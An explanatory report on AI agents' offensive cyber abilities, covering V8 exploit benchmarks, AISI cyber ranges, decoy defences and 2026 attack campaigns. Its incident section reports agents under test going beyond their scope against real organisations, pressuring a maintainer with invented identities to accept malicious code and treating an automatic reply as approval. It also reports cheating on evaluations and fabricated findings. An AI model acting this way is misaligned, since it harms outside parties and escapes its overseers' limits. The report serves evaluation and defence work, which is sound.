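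2. Trigger the flaw, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the fixed one (3 steps).
3. Gain controlled access to memory inside the V8 sandbox (4 steps).
4. Learn where things are in memory outside the sandbox, and read or change them (5 steps).
5. Take control of the program and run the attacker's own code (2 steps).

The agent receives the fix and a short description but no triggering input. This setup is the reverse of ExploitGym's and closer to the position of an attacker who has just read a published fix.

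Lee and Brumley limit each run to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. They prefer this to a time limit, which would penalise models whose provider was slow that day. Each agent gets three runs per flaw, and the results count every step it completes in any of them.

Programs do all the grading. To show that it can read memory outside the sandbox, for example, an agent has to return a random number that the grader has just put there. The grader repeats the test three times with new values and gives credit only if the exploit works every time. This caught 429 submissions that relied on a fixed memory address, which the agent had guessed or had seen on an earlier attempt.

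Lee and Brumley warn that their scores don't measure how often attacks would succeed in practice, where an attacker may not know the target's exact version.

### Where models stopped

The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each model took to each tier, using Lee and Brumley's standard framework.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Controlled memory inside the sandbox | Got past the sandbox | Ran its own code |
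|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nearly every model reached the faulty code, a step that mostly requires reading the fix. Of the eight publicly available models, the weaker ones usually got no further than triggering the flaw. The stronger ones gained some control of memory, but only GPT-5.5 among them escaped the sandbox. It did so on two flaws, and on one of them it also took control of the program but did not manage to run its own code.

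GPT-5.5 completed that last step on the same flaw when Lee and Brumley ran it in OpenAI's coding framework, at a cost of $17.80. A week later, Cheng and colleagues counted two such successes on the public leaderboard for a model in a proprietary framework. Either way, the framework made much less difference than the choice of model.

The public models made the most progress on flaws in V8's handling of WebAssembly, a compact code format that browsers run alongside JavaScript, because the relevant code is small and self-contained. They gained no control of memory through flaws in the part of V8 that compiles JavaScript while a page is running, where a flaw's effect depends on several stages of processing and their timing. Mythos Preview exploited both types of flaw.

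The sandbox stopped Mythos Preview, the strongest model, on 14 of the 35 flaws (40%) that gave it control of memory inside the sandbox. On the other 21, it got out and nearly always finished the attack. Lee and Brumley say that the sandbox was no barrier to Mythos Preview, but they support this with the 21 flaws on which the model had already escaped.

In a second set of runs, the framework prompted agents to keep going or submit what they had. This helped some models and hurt others. GPT-5.5 gained control of memory on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 16 flaws with prompting and 18 without. Cheng and colleagues combine these two results and count 21 different flaws, about half of the benchmark.

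Anthropic ran the Claude models itself in this benchmark too, then gave the results and records to Lee and Brumley, who verified them. One success is hard to explain as recall of a known exploit. The public exploits for the flaw CVE-2023-6702 worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee and the author of an earlier exploit had privately discussed the approach it used and dismissed it as too complex.

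Mythos Preview's runs cost an average of $204, or about $1,400 for each flaw it fully exploited. Bugcrowd, a bounty-programme company where Brumley also works, says a new exploit giving full control through a known V8 flaw is worth at least $10,000. The comparison is rough because Google's bounty requires an exploit that works against the version of V8 currently in use.

Mythos Preview's success rate on V8 with the sandbox on was 44% in ExploitBench and 9% in ExploitGym. Much of the difference probably comes from which flaws they used. ExploitBench drew on a public tracker of V8 exploits, while ExploitGym included many crashes that nobody had exploited. ExploitBench also allowed three runs, and ExploitGym tested the sandbox only on tasks that the model had already solved.

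### Scores since June 2026

The table gives scores for models released since June 2026, taken from *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the safeguards that ordinary users encounter. The ExploitGym scores for Claude Fable come from Mythos, a version of the model with fewer safeguards.

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym | Newer V8 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
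| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 30.3% | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 28.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 22.0% | – |

Astra's 100% depends partly on how OpenAI calculates the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says a flaw earns full marks if the model runs its own code in any of five tries. The public leaderboard instead averages the share of steps completed across runs, according to Epoch AI. AppSec Adventures' *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that, on that measure, Mythos Preview completed 9.55 of the 16 steps, or about 60%, without prompting in mid-May. Comparing that 60% with Astra's 100% would be misleading. A fairer comparison counts the flaws on which each model ran its own code at least once, which gives 41 for Astra in five tries and 18 for Mythos Preview in three.

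That comparison still favours Astra, because the model may have seen exploits for these flaws in its training data. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, the flaw on which Mythos Preview had done well. Astra then recalled a different V8 flaw, from 2024, and used it to run its own code. ExploitBench's later steps test what an agent achieves but not which flaw it used. Lee and Brumley had presented their graders as an advantage over benchmarks that need a separate check of which flaw was used, but Astra's result shows that ExploitBench needs one too.

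To reduce this problem, OpenAI put together a newer set of 20 serious V8 flaws from June to August 2026, which became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it. The scoring also changed, so the fall from 100% does not measure how much Astra had memorised. Only full code execution counts as success on the new set. The score is also probably an average over several tries rather than the best of five, because 39% of 20 is not a whole number. The new tests also include official releases of Chrome, and OpenAI says that some of the flaws may not allow code execution.

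Models can also succeed on the newer set without relying only on known flaws. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra found two zero-days during the test and used them in an attack. The 39% is therefore a less exact measure of skill with known flaws, but the attack is also strong evidence that Astra can do more than repeat published exploits.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5% on the newer flaws partly because of the 300-turn limit. OpenAI says the model scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Lee and Brumley had concluded that the turn limit did not hold the public models back in May, because failed runs did not cluster at the limit, but that conclusion does not apply to Sol.

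The rise on ExploitGym, from Mythos Preview's 17.5% in May to Astra's 42.4% in September, also reflects both better models and easier conditions. OpenAI used a revised version of the benchmark with 869 tasks and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could run. It also kept the agent offline, which makes cheating and escape harder. Agents running ExploitGym had earlier compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI says the time limit makes little difference to its own models, but Mythos Preview would clearly have gained from more than two hours.

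Astra's score corresponds to about 368 solved tasks, compared with 239 for all the runs in the May study combined. Many tasks that had looked impossible were therefore solvable, but too hard for the earlier models.

In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the level of Mythos Preview to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Sol, which OpenAI already offers to the public, appears to have reached that level sooner. But Sol was tested without its usual safeguards, so its scores don't show what an ordinary user can do with it.

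### Tests on finished products

OpenAI also tested Astra on complete products, a browser and an operating system. These tests help show how much mitigations slow down a strong agent, but they don't measure skill with known flaws, because the model had to find its own zero-days. Astra broke out of the browser's sandbox after 29 hours, but experts then found that the tested build lacked some of the mitigations in the public release. OpenAI asked the model to adapt its exploit to the public release, and it succeeded in another 12 hours. On a hardened configuration of the operating system, it went from an ordinary account to full control within 12 hours.

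Irregular, an outside company, reached a more cautious conclusion in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests on current software and hardware without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

OpenAI and Irregular tested Astra on different targets and under different conditions. OpenAI gave it internet access, the browser's source code and up to 64 sub-agents, while Irregular kept it off the internet. The extra resources may explain the different results, or Irregular's hardest targets may have been better protected. Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right because OpenAI has withheld the names of the products it tested, whose users may not yet have a fix.

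## Red-team tests and simulated networks

Most of the benchmarks described so far test an agent on one vulnerable program. An attacker inside a company's network must also find out which machines exist, pick one, use what they find there (often a password) to reach the next, and keep track of everything for hours. Researchers test these skills in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of several machines.

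Much of the published evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, sometimes before their release. In April 2026 it reported that a model had completed one of its ranges (simulated networks) for the first time. By December, two newer models had completed a far better protected range in every uninterrupted run. Nobody was defending either network, though. Experiments with decoys suggest that agents do much worse when a defender has prepared for them, but companies that sell such defences ran many of those experiments.

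### The Last Ones

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in from outside, for example through a known flaw in a public web server.

Long attacks are hard because one failed step can end them. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability *p*, it completes a 32-step attack with probability *p*^32, which is about 3% when *p* is 90% and 72% when *p* is 99%. Real agents can retry a step or find a way round it, so the formula underestimates their chances, but it shows how a small gain in reliability can greatly increase the share of attacks completed.

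*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper, compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, none of which finished the range. AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. The table combines these results with later ones from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026. A token is a short piece of text, and the token budget limits how much text the model can process in a run.

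| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed (of 32) | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | Up to 100 million | – | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Up to 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |

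Ten runs are too few to rank the models that finished. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview might have done better on The Last Ones by luck, but results from a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, make luck less likely to be the whole explanation. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The April version of the model never completed it because it got stuck in the office part of the network, while the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

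In some cases, a larger token budget helped as much as a better model. The paper reports that each tenfold increase in tokens added roughly the same number of completed steps. For Opus 4.6, going from 10 million to 100 million tokens added about six steps. Increasing the budget takes more money but no extra skill from the person running the agent. AISI expected Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens.

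Counting steps overstates the progress of partial runs because the later steps take longer. In the best run in the paper, an agent completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the researchers estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack (43%). The estimate of human time is uncertain, because the institute's April report puts the whole attack at 20 hours.

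### Measuring skill in human hours

AISI also tracks progress with a time horizon, which is the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need to complete it. The researchers run a model on every task in the test suite, measure how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer, and estimate the length at which it would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes.

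They then fit an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. In November 2025, AISI estimated *d* at eight months, a figure the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published that December in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. AISI had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months by February 2026, which raised the implied annual growth of the horizon from almost threefold to almost sixfold.

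Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it can't tell whether they are exceptions or the start of a faster trend, partly because its tasks have become too easy. Only six tasks take a human eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and also completed the sixth when the researchers removed the token limit. These results make the models' horizons hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on success rates falling as tasks get longer.

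Agents were limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, a fraction of what they get in the ranges. The institute keeps the limit low to compare new models with old ones, and accepts that the results understate what new models can do. The human times are also rough, because experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks and the other times are estimates.

Other researchers have found similar rates of growth. The research company Lyptus, working with ten security professionals, estimated that the horizon for offensive cyber tasks had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, compared with every 9.8 months since 2019, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from software engineering data collected by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. The exact rates aren't comparable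 because Lyptus measured the task length at which models succeed half the time.

The tasks used to measure horizons test separate skills, such as working out what a program does without its source code, in small self-contained set-ups. A horizon of several hours therefore doesn't mean that a model can attack a company for that long. Mythos Preview never failed the suite's longest tasks, but even its newer version failed to finish The Last Ones in four of ten attempts.

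### A better protected network

AISI planted weaknesses in The Last Ones so that the attack would be possible, but it planted none in Zero Energy, a newer range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research areas, encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators, and software on each machine that blocks suspicious activity. The agent has to gain administrator control of the research area. AISI had expected every model released in 2026 to fail, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

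Instead, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
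| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

These results are much less likely to be luck than those on The Last Ones. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were only 74%, it would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 40. The gap between Sol and GPT-6 Astra is far wider than on ExploitGym, where Sol solved 30% of tasks and GPT-6 Astra 42%. A long attack may magnify a moderate difference in skill, as in the *p*^32 example. A typical GPT-6.2 Astra run cost less than the roughly $260 that GPT-5.5 needed, on average, for each success on a single ExploitGym flaw.

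The agents had no list of steps and no hint about where to look. They guessed how the protected services worked, tested their guesses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The result therefore covers more than the exploitation of known vulnerabilities. The machines had none of the fixes released since September 2026, so they may have had some known flaws, but the agents could not look these up without internet access.

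A misconfigured router made the range easier than its designers intended. It let the agents reach internal services without first taking over the machines on the network's edge. In effect they started inside the network, though without a password, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The next version will test outside and inside starts separately. Until then, results from Zero Energy can show what these models do after a break-in but provide little evidence of how well they can break in.

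Other conditions favoured the agents. AISI tested the models without their safeguards. It had to turn off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because the feature didn't work well in the simulation. The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real companies use. But it also lacked the old and forgotten systems that make many real networks easy to attack. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks the simulated network may have been more secure than many live company networks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

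The range differed most from a well-run company in having no active defenders. Its protective software could block an action, but no person or AI system investigated alerts, disconnected machines or changed passwords. The Last Ones had no protective software either, and agents were not penalised for triggering alerts. A run of 15 or 43 hours would give a competent security team plenty of time to react if it noticed the attack. Haigh says the results are no evidence that a model could evade such a team. The results are no evidence against that possibility either. The undefended range is the more relevant test for the many organisations that have no such team.

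### Decoys as alarms

Defenders can plant things that only an intruder would touch. A honeypot is a fake system or page, and a honeytoken is a fake password or file that sets off an alarm when someone uses it. Both techniques are decades old, and several groups have now tried them on AI agents.

The best-known figure comes from Horizon3, a company that sells automated attack testing. Its chief executive, Snehal Antani, told Kantrowitz in a Big Technology interview that AI clicks on decoys 92% of the time, compared with 37% for expert human hackers. Horizon3 sponsored the interview, and it advertises its deception products in *Beyond the Perimeter*.

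The company's report, *Hacking the Hackers* (2026), gives a lower figure. It summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton of Horizon3, in which 21 models took the bait 78.5% of the time on average. Only four models reached 92%. The lowest rate was 61%, well above the human average.

The models answered a questionnaire and did not carry out any attacks. They read 174 samples of what an intruder might see, such as lists of files or replies from a web server, and marked the lines they would attack. The human figure comes from 47 people who had taken part in an earlier study. The models also did better than the people at marking real weaknesses (77.6% compared with 44%). Both gaps could be partly because the models marked more lines, which carried no penalty. An agent told that an alarm would end its attack might be more selective.

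When a model wrote that a target might be a trap, it attacked the target anyway 73% of the time. Across the 21 models, how often a model identified traps had almost no correlation with how often it avoided them. A more capable model therefore won't necessarily be harder to catch, at least until a developer or attacker trains it to avoid targets it identifies as possible traps.

The study also found that people attacked real weaknesses 22% less often when decoys were present, but the models showed no significant drop. Horizon3 concludes that decoys can reveal an AI attacker but won't keep it away from anything valuable.

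Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested ten models in a live cloud environment and found that they took a critical action within 14 minutes on average. The decoys gave about eight minutes' warning, according to SecurityBrief UK. Few security teams could investigate an alert and shut out an intruder by hand that quickly, so the response would probably have to be automatic.

### Diverting and stopping agents

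Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, tested such an automatic response on real web flaws. Before an attack, two agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 studied each application, without being told about the flaw, and planned fake pages and passwords for it. A router then monitored each visitor. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a spot the plan had marked as risky, the router sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application with fake data.

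The researchers used the 40 flaws from CVE-Bench and 20 new ones. One attacker was Opus 4.8 itself, and the other was the attack kit ARTEX running a DeepSeek model. Neither had descriptions of the flaws. The table shows how many real applications each attacker compromised.

| Attacker and flaws | Without decoys | With decoys and rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, CVE-Bench | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
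| ARTEX, CVE-Bench | 20 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| ARTEX, new flaws | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

ARTEX's zero on CVE-Bench is weaker evidence than it looks because only 31 of the 40 defended runs were valid. The first row is also weak evidence, because Roh and colleagues designed the defence using observations of Opus 4.8 on the same 40 tasks. The 20 new flaws are the fairest test because the researchers did not use them to design the defence. The same grader judged the runs with and without decoys, so any faults in CVE-Bench's grading should affect the comparison less than the raw scores.

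The decoys did little to stop ARTEX from building exploits, but in about half of the defended runs its exploit worked on the decoy copy instead of the real target. On 30 of 120 defended tasks, the agent reported a planted secret to its operator as genuine, and in 20 of those cases it had no working exploit. A criminal who relied on such reports would waste time or try to sell worthless data.

The defence fails if an attack succeeds before the router identifies the attacker. Identification was easy in the experiment because each attacker had its own connection. On the open internet, an attacker who changed address would look like a new visitor and start again on the real application. Rerouting still appears to matter a great deal. Roh and colleagues cite another system, AgentTrap, which put decoys next to the real flaw but left the flaw within reach, and reduced successful attacks only from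 95.8% to 79.2%.

Other defences try to stop the agent altogether. In *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky showed that defenders can trap agents in endless loops and even induce an agent to run the defender's code, which might give the defender access to the attacker's machines. Tracebit used a decoy containing text meant to make an agent halt. Opus 4.8 gained administrator access in 93% of runs without the text and in none with it.

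In a later test, Tracebit (2026) combined nine techniques against seven models, and the average number of goals an agent reached per run fell from 2.48 to 0.23. Booz Allen, a consultancy that also sells defences against AI attackers, reports a reduction of more than 95% when it linked decoys to automatic responses. Both companies chose the set-up and the two-hour time limit, and both profit from a large effect. Roh and colleagues, who work at a university, found an effect of similar size, which makes the vendors' figures more believable.

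Attackers may adapt. Roh and colleagues' instructions warned agents about suspiciously convenient shortcuts, and the warning did not protect them, but the researchers also cite work in which different instructions made agents good at spotting honeypots. A trick that relies on a specific weakness in current models could stop working after an update. Sending a suspected attacker to a copy should remain effective for longer, because it works even if the agent's exploit succeeds.

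Antani says that current models are "not good at all" in actively defended networks. The Zero Energy result shows that strong passwords, encryption and automatic blocking don't make a network safe from the newest models. But AISI's range had no active defenders, while Roh and colleagues and Horizon3 tested models older than Astra. The strongest attackers and the strongest defences were therefore tested in different experiments.

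### When agents leave the test

Testing an agent that can attack networks is itself risky. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that agents working on a cyber range had begun to act against real people and organisations. The institute stopped the tests within about an hour, reviewed all 122 runs, and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them.

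Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These percentages are imprecise measures of how often each model misbehaves, because the runs influenced each other and most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single agent. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

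In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real harm but says that several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on human vigilance.

The agents reached the internet without escaping from their sandbox, because the institute had given them access so that they could download tools. It had also switched off the developers' filters to measure the models' full ability. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within its limits, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and some that they were not, but did not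 explain what they were allowed to do on the internet. AISI could not establish when the agents identified their targets as real.

AISI's incident was one of several that summer. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test earlier in July, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered three organisations' systems during its own tests. A week before its incident, AISI had reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber skill. An agent that looks for any route to the flag can invalidate a test score or, if it can reach systems outside the test, harm the people who rely on them.

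AISI later tested this behaviour in a simulation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. After AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets.

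Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. It received an automatic reply telling it to use its judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic.

The 29.2% figure reflects the model's inclination to attack as well as its ability, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate like those on the ranges. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation. That could have made it more willing to attack, because nobody would get hurt, or more careful, because somebody was probably checking. AISI thinks the model might attempt the same outside a simulation. AISI had again switched off OpenAI's standard filters, which are designed to block such attacks.

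After the July incident, AISI decided to justify internet access case by case and to watch tests as they run. It kept the agents offline for Zero Energy. Working offline protects outsiders but makes the test less realistic, because a real attacker's agent can download tools and look up published exploits. An offline test may therefore understate what an agent can do, particularly with known vulnerabilities.

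## Attacks by AI agents observed in the field

Criminals and spies have used AI agents against real organisations since at least 2025. In three large campaigns from 2026, confirmed or reported success rates ranged from about one in 20 to one in two, but the investigators counted attempts and successes differently. Agents got in through known vulnerabilities, guessed passwords, old keys, badly configured services and, in one case, a new flaw they had found themselves.

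### GTG-1002 and its critics

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic believes that the Chinese state sponsors the group. Only a few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic also claimed that AI had done 80–90% of the work. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* points out that the full report gives this figure as a share of "tactical operations", while the company's website gives it as a share of the whole campaign.

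The share of operations that people perform is a poor measure of how much an attack depends on them. Someone who picks the targets and decides when to break in performs few of the operations but makes the most important decisions.

Some security experts were unconvinced. Dan Tentler, co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see the logs. He also asked how attackers could so easily get the models to do what they wanted when he had so much trouble doing the same. Bob Rudis of GreyNoise accepted that AI speeds up attacks and probably lowers labour costs for a small fraction of attackers, but he saw no meaningful change in the threat. He thought defenders might gain more than attackers, because defenders have more data.

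Anthropic's own account supports some of this scepticism. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work. Palo Alto Networks (2025), a security company, took the campaign more seriously and judged the agent effective in all the key phases of the attack. But it was interpreting Anthropic's findings, so its view isn't independent confirmation.

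Tentler's request for logs was reasonable, because outsiders at the time had to rely on the company that made the model. In 2026, several security companies, and in one case journalists, read attackers' instructions and agents' records themselves.

### An agent that searched while a person broke in

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, described a campaign by a Chinese-speaking attacker who gave orders to an AI agent through the messaging service Telegram. This record of an attack by an AI agent, one of the first, came to light because the agent had accidentally started a file server in its home directory, which exposed the attacker's files. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that his team could read the configuration files and the instructions to the model.

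According to Security Affairs' *AI Runs the Hack*, the agent narrowed a large set of systems to three that ran a vulnerable software version. Unit 42 estimated that this saved hundreds of hours of manual work. The agent then tried to exploit the three systems and failed.

The campaign as a whole succeeded. Unit 42 confirmed that the attacker stole data from three Citrix NetScaler systems, which control access to company networks, and ran commands on 11 servers running Marimo, a programming tool. Both attacks used flaws with 2026 CVE numbers. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* attributes the confirmed damage to manual exploitation. In this case, then, the agent sped up the search for machines with known vulnerabilities, and a person exploited them.

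### Criminals' control panels

Later in 2026, agents began to complete break-ins themselves. Many of the documented attacks used Cairn, a free framework. Its developer describes it as a general problem-solving engine and has said it was not designed for hacking. The operator gives Cairn a starting point and a goal, and Cairn records each result as a new fact for the model to build on.

In September, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that criminals had used Cairn and two other free frameworks against online retailers. Gambit reconstructed the campaign from a server the attackers had used to stage their work. The attackers stole more than 600,000 records of unexpired payment cards and planted code to capture more. Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* reports at least 27 compromised companies, while Reuters reports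 25. Neither gives the number of companies attacked, so the success rate is unknown. In August, Gambit had reported that Russian-speaking extortionists used the AI coding tool Cursor to break into seven organisations.

From about 2 October, Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, searched the internet for Cairn control panels that their operators had left open. He found about two dozen in malicious use, which NorForge linked to three groups of financially motivated attackers. The panels let him watch the agents at work, so he could count failures as well.

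The largest group, run by a Chinese speaker, began attacking online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan on 25 September. The operator's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long. Reuters reported that the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites by mid-October. Help Net Security reported more than 1,100 attack projects, of which roughly one in ten reached its goal. The totals may differ because they were counted at different times or because a project is not the same unit as a site.

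Successful attacks took just under 23 hours on average, and Báo Gia Lai's *Tin tặc dùng AI xâm nhập website* reports that some tasks ran for more than five days. Few people would spend that long on an ordinary online shop. In one attack that impressed Fagerland, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems and found a control panel. After hours of trial and error, they reported that they had made the server run their commands.

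Reuters independently reviewed the attacker's records, identified more than 100 companies as breached, and contacted them. The farm equipment maker Deere said it had taken "necessary remediation actions" and saw no sign that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja said the attack had affected a separate site with only product support information. The engine maker Cummins was investigating a possible attack on a site run by a supplier. Two smaller businesses acknowledged that the attacker had got in. The others did not reply, and Reuters could not establish how much data the attacker took.

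These replies support the claim that agents can break into companies with very little supervision. They also suggest that some of the break-ins were less serious than the victims' names make them sound, because a product support site may have no connection to the systems that run the company.

### Espionage with Cairn and ARTEX

Spies have used the same framework on fewer, more carefully chosen targets. Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) describes a campaign from August and September. Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* gives the fullest figures. The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, and gained unauthorised access to 10 of them or took their data. Seven of the targets supplied the semiconductor and advanced manufacturing industries,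 three worked in defence or defence policy, and four were human rights or civil society groups.

Unit 42 has moderate confidence that the attackers were collecting intelligence for China. It thinks one person or a small team ran the whole campaign. The campaign included attacks on 19 organisations within two weeks. Individual operations lasted from 20 minutes to more than 50 hours. The operator often typed little more than a domain name and a one-line goal.

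People did some of the preparation. One task, against a supplier of semiconductor equipment, contained the addresses of the company's remote-access gateways and shared passwords for several sites, which somebody had collected beforehand. The attackers had also added their own package of exploitation skills to Cairn, and they appear to have switched to a stronger model for second attempts on targets where a weaker one had failed.

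CrowdStrike, a security company, found that a group it calls Vapor Panda, which it links to China, had used the attack kit ARTEX in an espionage campaign against more than 200 organisations in 11 days from 17 October. The targets included foreign ministries and telecommunications companies. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* reports that 19 of the targeted organisations were in the United States. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group was active inside nine organisations, where it installed a backdoor (software that lets an attacker return). CrowdStrike also saw the group try common passwords at 12 or more others.

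The Vapor Panda operator was more involved than the one NorForge watched. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that recovered records show the operator stepping in with instructions when the agents had to make a decision. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a file copied from the body's mail server in 2022. The file contained keys that the body had probably never replaced, and the agent used them to read people's mailboxes. The agent then reached the internal network with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak.

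In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that attackers had been using the ARTEX kit since at least August against organisations in finance, government, technology, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*. The alert confirms that use of ARTEX went well beyond one group, but the list of sectors gives little indication of how often the attacks worked.

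The security company Kaspersky described another campaign, in which attackers broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand and brought in an AI agent later. They entered through a compromised database server, looked around for about a day and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the part of an AI framework that carries out commands, it took three to four days to gain control of the administrator accounts for the whole network. The cyber ranges test this stage of an attack, and the result matches what agents achieved there.

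### Why the success rates differ

The table compares the three campaigns for which investigators have published both a number of targets and a number of successes.

| Campaign | Attempts | Successes | What counted as a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shops (NorForge) | More than 1,100 projects | About one in ten | The agent reached the operator's goal |
| Chosen organisations (Unit 42) | At least 19 organisations | 10 | Unauthorised access or theft of data |
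| Chosen organisations (CrowdStrike) | More than 200 organisations | 9 confirmed | Attacker active inside the network |

By Unit 42's figures, the attacks breached up to 53% of the targeted organisations. Dividing the 10 breaches by the 25 operations would not give a valid success rate, because some targets faced more than one operation and, as EconoTimes' *Unit 42 Reports AI-Assisted Intrusions at 10 Organizations* (2026) notes, Unit 42 could not link every operation to a specific target.

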